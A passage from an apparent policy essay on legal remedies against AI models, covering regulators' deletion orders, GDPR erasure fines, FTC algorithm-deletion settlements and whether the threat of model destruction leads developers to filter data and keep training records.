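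### No order against a frontier model

No regulator is known to have ordered a developer to destroy a frontier language model. The models in the cases above recognised faces or scored customers, and the orders do not give their sizes. One widely used design for face recognition has about 65 million weights. If Everalbum's models were about that size, then Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion weights, is more than 500 times larger, and the biggest language models are even larger.

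Regulators and courts have had chances to go further. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board accepts that an authority could order a developer to erase a whole model if a milder measure would not be enough. In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court for training Grok on Europeans' posts. The case ended when X promised to stop using those posts, and Grok stayed online.

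When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, it asked for models trained on its articles to be destroyed, but no court is known to have granted this. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. It had to delete the pirated files but could keep its models. NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law journal, argues that such remedies risk being followed formally with little practical effect, because models retain what they learned from the files.

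The American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 had a more severe immediate effect, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. But Anthropic kept the weights, so it could restore the service later. A recall under the EU AI Act would also leave the developer with its own copy.

Regulators have mostly sought changes in how frontier developers behave. A Dutch court ordered X and xAI to stop Grok generating sexualised images of people without their consent in the Netherlands, and set a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant that disobeyed, according to AllMind AI's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. By October 2026, ten leading developers had changed their data protection practices or promised to do so after the UK regulator intervened, according to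 Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents*, published on 4 December 2026, describes similar talks about AI agents and model training.

### Ordinary fines

Under the GDPR, a company that violates the right to erasure can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €400 million. At €100,000 a day, the Dutch penalty would take almost eleven years to reach that amount.

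Actual fines for erasure failures are usually tiny by comparison. A Finnish fine of €75,000 was later reduced to €70,000, or 0.35 per cent of €20 million, and a Dutch fine was €6,000, or 0.03 per cent. Ireland's regulator, which oversees many of the largest technology companies, settles most erasure complaints amicably. Typically the company erases the data and the person drops the complaint.

A settlement is often a good result for the person who asked for erasure, because they wanted that more than a punishment. It would work less well for a dangerous capability, because the general public is at risk and nobody could accept a settlement on its behalf.

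Regulators have imposed larger penalties, but some have had little effect. Sweden fined Google $7.9 million in 2020, and Spain fined it €10 million in 2022, partly for obstructing erasure requests. Clearview is not known to have paid any of its European fines, and a court in Rome annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI.

### Whether severe remedies fall on small firms and small models

Regulators have ordered deletion even by companies strong enough to resist. Jotwell lists seven FTC orders between 2019 and 2024, and the order against Alipay makes eight. Five of the eight concerned large businesses: WW, Rite Aid, Alipay, the antivirus company Avast and Amazon's subsidiary Ring, which makes security cameras. Ring had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to CyberScoop.

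The prediction is more accurate for models. None of the five large businesses is known to have lost a model that was central to its business. Everalbum may have lost one, since it sold face recognition, but it had already closed its photo app, and the company survived. Amazon lost some of Ring's algorithms but kept Alexa's, and Anthropic kept its language models after a $1.5 billion settlement. Regulators and companies seem to have accepted deletion mainly when the owner could replace the model or do without it.

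There are other explanations. Six of the seven FTC orders came before 2024, at a time when few large language models were in wide use and regulators had only begun to investigate them. Everalbum and Kakao Pay used their own customers' data in ways the customers had not agreed to, while the legality of training on public web pages is less settled. The FTC's priorities have also changed. The OkCupid settlement, which The Next Web describes as the agency's first privacy case of its kind under its current chair, requires no compliance programme.

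A removal mandate would put more pressure on this pattern, because the models with the most dangerous capabilities will often be the most valuable. Hutson and colleagues argue that remedies should match the harm, from targeted unlearning for lesser violations to deletion for the worst. On that principle, officials could justify destroying even a very expensive model if it gave serious help with a pandemic pathogen. But they would face strong opposition. According to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026), both advocates and opponents of AI regulation criticized the June 2026 order, although it was only a suspension.

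### Whether the threat makes developers prepare

The second prediction is that developers will prepare for removal before training if they could otherwise lose the whole model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs €100 million to train, and that the developer could spend €1 million on filtering the data and keeping records well enough to avoid a deletion order. Counting only the training cost, the preparation is worthwhile if the chance of such an order is above 1 per cent. If the only risk were a €20 million fine, the chance would have to be above 5 per cent, and if it were a €70,000 fine, the preparation would never be worthwhile.

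Paravision's conduct fits the prediction. In its 2022 report, the company said it trains its products only on public datasets, pictures from consenting employees, and images from suppliers whose contracts require them to obtain consent. But this is the company's own account. It had also published its ethical principles and closed the app before the FTC proposed the order, so it may have been responding to the investigation, bad publicity or the market.

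There is little sign that these orders have had a wider effect. When academics briefed regulators in mid-2025, more than five years after the Cambridge Analytica order, developers still did not routinely use unlearning. The exact training logs that would let a developer remove data with little computation were still mostly a research idea. Developers have filtered hazardous biology out of training data, but they present this as a safety measure, and no deletion order was in prospect when they did it.

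This may only mean that the threat has not been credible for large models. An FTC commissioner called the Alexa settlement a warning to AI companies, but its terms let Amazon keep its existing models. Two other problems could weaken deletion orders. Investigators can use the same records that help a developer remove data to find out what data it used, so a company that fears losing its model has a reason to keep fewer of them. And an order issued after a developer has published its weights cannot destroy other people's copies.

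A removal mandate could address the first problem by requiring the records and treating their absence as a violation. It could also make the threat easier to carry out by starting with a lighter penalty than destruction. For example, a regulator could suspend a hosted model, give the developer until its next training run to remove the capability, and order deletion only if the developer missed that deadline. For open-weight models, the regulator would have to act before release by refusing permission to publish, in which case the developer would lose sales but keep the model.
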